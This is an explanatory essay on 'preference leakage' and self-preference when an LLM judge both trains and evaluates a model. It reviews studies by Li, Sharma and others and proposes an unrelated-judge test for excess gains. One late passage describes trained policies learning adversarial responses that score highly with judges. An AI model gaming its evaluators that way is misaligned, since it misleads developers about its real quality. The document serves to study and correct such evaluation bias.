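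With an existing dataset, it may be simpler to discard the affected pairs. If the models in UltraFeedback were drawn evenly, discarding every pair with a GPT-4 response would remove about 12% of the possible pairs, and discarding those with a GPT-3.5 response as well would remove about 23% in total.

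## When the judge that shaped a model also measures its progress

After training a policy on a judge's preferences, a developer can most easily measure its improvement with the same judge. If the policy wrote both responses in every training pair, any authorship bonus cancelled out during training. It may not cancel out in the evaluation, which compares the trained policy with another model or its own earlier version. Training has moved only one of the two towards the judge's preferences.

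Suppose, in an invented example, that a policy and a rival model start out equally good, so the policy wins 50% of comparisons. Training improves the policy's responses by 0.3 and also moves them toward the style the training judge favors, which adds another 0.5 to that judge's scores. An unbiased judge now prefers the policy 57% of the time, but the training judge prefers it 69% of the time. A developer who measures progress with the training judge reports a gain of 19 percentage points, although only 7 of them come from better responses.

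A bonus that the judge already gave the policy's responses before training does less harm. If that bonus is 0.8 throughout, the win rate goes from 69% to 75%. Both figures are too high, but the gain of 6 points is about right. The measured gain is misleading when the bonus grows during training, as the policy imitates text the judge wrote or learns from the judge's preferences.

### Students and related judges

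Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Preference Leakage*. The title is their term for a test score that is too high because the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. They call the model trained on this data the student.

The supplier and the judge can be the same model, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT. One can also inherit from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's text.

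In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the assistant versions might already have learned from some other model's text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

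On AlpacaEval, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates against each other:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. To turn this into a single number, Li and colleagues calculate for each student

(win rate from its own judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

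and take the mean of the two results. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, so its result is (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95, or 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, which gives (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05, or 16.9%. The leakage score is the mean, 18.4%.

When two students are about evenly matched, this score is close to the simple difference between the judges' results, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. That difference adds together any bias each judge has toward its own student. If the judges are equally biased, each overrates its own student by about 9 points, but the score would be the same if one judge were fair and the other overrated its student by about 18.

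### How large the leakage was

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. To see which judges caused the high scores, the researchers had three people compare the students' responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the human majority, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth judge, its pairings with GPT-4o and Gemini scored 10% to 15%, and its pairing with Llama scored close to zero or below.

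A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate the same style and both students write in it, the judges will agree with each other. The score won't reveal this shared bias because it doesn't include ratings from a judge unrelated to both students.

Further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini varied how closely the judge was related to the supplier of the training text:

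| Relation between the supplier and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Supplier had itself trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Supplier had itself trained on the judge's text, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

In the inheritance results, almost all of the leakage remained even though the student never saw any text by its judge. It learned from another Mistral model that had learned from the judge. The low figure for older versions is harder to interpret because those judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models, and a judge that often guesses will show little preference for anything.

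The researchers also mixed the judge's text with human writing or with text from many other models. Leakage rose with the share of the judge's text, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Li and colleagues also compared the ranks of three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT-generated text, on two public leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, ranked them an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, where people vote. Li and colleagues call this a substantial impact, but three models are too few to support that claim.

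### Learning from text and learning from preferences

Li and colleagues also tested training on AI feedback, as distinct from fine-tuning on another model's answers. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written examples, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between two responses to every prompt, and used DPO to train a separate copy of the model on each judge's choices.

| How the student learned | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
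|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's text | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the judge's preferences | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Training with DPO caused less than a quarter as much leakage as fine-tuning on the judge's full answers. Full answers expose the student to the judge's tone, layout and word choice, while a preference label indicates only which of two existing texts the judge preferred.

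The 5.2% may not be reliably different from zero. When the researchers reworded the judges' instructions in the main experiment, one Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7% and another from −1.5% to 4.5%. A single round of DPO on fixed pairs also doesn't show how far a policy would move in a long run of reinforcement learning, where training can keep pushing it toward whatever the judge rewards. The paper also leaves unclear whether one model wrote both responses in each pair, so the result can't be read as a measurement for same-model comparisons.

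### Trying to detect it

A judge might favour its students because it recognises them. To test this, Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a response came from a model trained on its own text. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time on single responses and 30% to 52% of the time on pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases. But BERT, a small text classifier, learned to identify which of the three students had written a response and was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

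The students had therefore picked up recognisable habits that the judges could not identify when asked, so a developer can't rule out leakage by asking the judge which model wrote a response. The classifier is a better detector, but it needs labelled examples from each student, and developers often don't disclose which models supplied their training data.

Rewriting the responses gave more direct evidence that these habits matter. Another model, Qwen3-8B, removed the style, the formatting or the characteristic wording from each response while trying to keep its meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell much less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%, so surface features explain only part of the effect.

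A smaller recent experiment found no leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 dental hygiene coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, and five judges scored the results. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured text learned from a related model, its scores should have risen faster with more training data than those of GPT-6.1 Sol, but by the researchers' criterion they did not.

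This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even the smallest training set may have taught the style, in which case the first measurement would already have included the bonus. The test had only 200 scenarios, many scores were at the top of the scale, and the researchers trained each version once. The judge and the supplier were also closely related models, not the same model, and Li and colleagues found much less leakage when the two are only related.

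### Gains from a judge stronger than the teacher

The same problem affects an influential early critique of AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued that open models improved so much when developers added AI feedback to ordinary fine-tuning because the usual recipe took its demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and its feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the design is still instructive.

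The researchers took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned several open models on a teacher's answers to 10% of them. For each remaining prompt, a judge compared two responses. They then used DPO to train the fine-tuned model on the judge's choices. With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as judge, this feedback stage could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But when the researchers skipped the feedback and fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, the models did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

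Each training pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned policy. Sharma and colleagues chose these mixed-model comparisons because they produced better models than taking both responses from the policy. In the usual recipe, the teacher was GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 judged pairs in which it had written neither response, though it may have favoured those from GPT-3.5, a related model. When GPT-4 was also the teacher, it had written one response in every pair, and a preference for its own responses could have affected the labels directly.

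GPT-4, the judge from training, also scored the final models, using the same prompt. It compared their answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The researchers chose this setup to give AI feedback its best chance. They reasoned that a policy trained on GPT-4's preferences should do especially well when GPT-4 grades it, so if plain fine-tuning still matched it, the case against AI feedback would be stronger.

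That reasoning is incomplete because fine-tuning also benefits from having the same judge. Training a model to imitate GPT-4's answers also moves it towards the kind of answer GPT-4 favours, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it moved the model much further than training on preferences did.

For Mistral-7B, Sharma and colleagues report a gain of 14.4 points from DPO on GPT-4's feedback and about 20 from fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers. If half of each leakage score is due to GPT, a rough estimate is that the shared judge would account for about 3 points of the DPO gain and 12 points of the fine-tuning gain. An unrelated judge might then have ranked DPO first.

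This estimate uses numbers from a different version of GPT-4 and a different kind of comparison. It probably also overstates the correction for fine-tuning, because the starting model had learned from GPT-3.5 and may already have had some of the GPT family's style. The shared judge could therefore plausibly have determined which method came out ahead, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gain from either method.

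Self-enhancement bias could also explain why feedback added so little when GPT-4 was the teacher. The researchers suggest that the policy may already have been good enough that it had nothing new to learn from GPT-4's choices. But the policy may instead have already had GPT-4's style, so it could gain no further bonus for matching that style. Both explanations predict the same win rates when GPT-4 is the only evaluator.

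A simulation in the paper shows that the finding can arise without a biased judge. A teacher chose among 100 possible actions and usually picked ones near the 80th percentile of quality, while a weaker policy picked ones near the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave better results than learning from accurate preferences between pairs of the policy's own actions, because those pairs contained hardly any good actions to reinforce. In the real experiments, however, every pair included a response from the teacher, so the simulation fits them only loosely.

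Sharma and colleagues could have run a more informative test, since they had trained some policies with GPT-4 as judge and others with Claude. If Claude had scored the GPT-4-trained policies and GPT-4 had scored the Claude-trained ones, the results would have shown how much of each gain depended on the evaluator.

### A test that exposes the difference

A fair test scores the policy before and after training with two judges, the one used in training and one from an unrelated family. Both judges should read the same responses, in both orders. The developer then calculates

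excess gain = gain according to the training judge − gain according to the unrelated judge

Gains are better measured in log-odds than in percentage points, because the same improvement looks smaller in percentage points when the win rate is already high. A gain of 0.3 in log-odds raises a policy's win rate from 50% to 57%, but only from 90% to 92%. In the example at the start of this section, the gain is 0.8 under the training judge and 0.3 under the unrelated judge, so the excess is 0.5.

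An excess can also arise because the unrelated judge is less able and misses real improvements. To separate the two explanations, the developer can train a second copy of the policy on the unrelated judge's labels and score both copies with both judges. If the unrelated judge is merely less able, its scores will show smaller gains for both copies. If each judge's scores show a larger gain for the copy trained on its labels, ability alone can't explain the pattern.

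The unrelated judge has to come from a different developer than the training judge, because Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across four open model families. A small open judge that learned from the training judge's verdicts is also unsuitable, since Liu and colleagues showed that such judges take on their teacher's preferences.

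The developer must also keep the second judge out of every earlier decision, because a developer who picks the checkpoint that this judge scores highest has begun to optimise for it too. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of this rule for models that rank children's stories by how well they fit a culture. The evaluation judge is not used in training, in deciding when to stop, or in choosing settings, prompts or models.

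Their experiment also shows that an independent judge may not be competent. The small Yi model they used for evaluation failed to return a valid score for 26% of the stories, and the small Llama model they used for training failed for 33%.

Even a capable, unrelated judge can share a weakness with the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to write adversarial responses, which scored highly both with the experiment's gold-standard judge and on Arena-Hard. The test therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from a language model. Software can check answers to mathematics questions, and code that has good tests. However, Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics questions and more on writing, which has no answer key. For writing, the developer needs people to compare a sample of responses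 without knowing which model wrote them, as in Google's direct-scoring experiment.

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish an excess gain from chance. With 805 questions and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.8 percentage points. The excess gain combines four win rates, so its standard error would be about 3.5 points if their errors were independent. In that case, an excess of 5 points could easily be chance. Having both judges score the same responses should reduce the error, because much of the random variation between questions then affects both.

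*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) ran a small test of this kind, although it improved an agent's prompt instead of training a model. Judges from one model family guided the changes and measured a gain of 0.069 on 12 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, from another family, measured a gain of 0.129 on the same tasks, so the improvement did not depend on the original judges' preferences. One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the verdicts. The original judge agreed with 80% of these labels on factual support. Most of its errors were too lenient, which would raise scores both before and after the changes.
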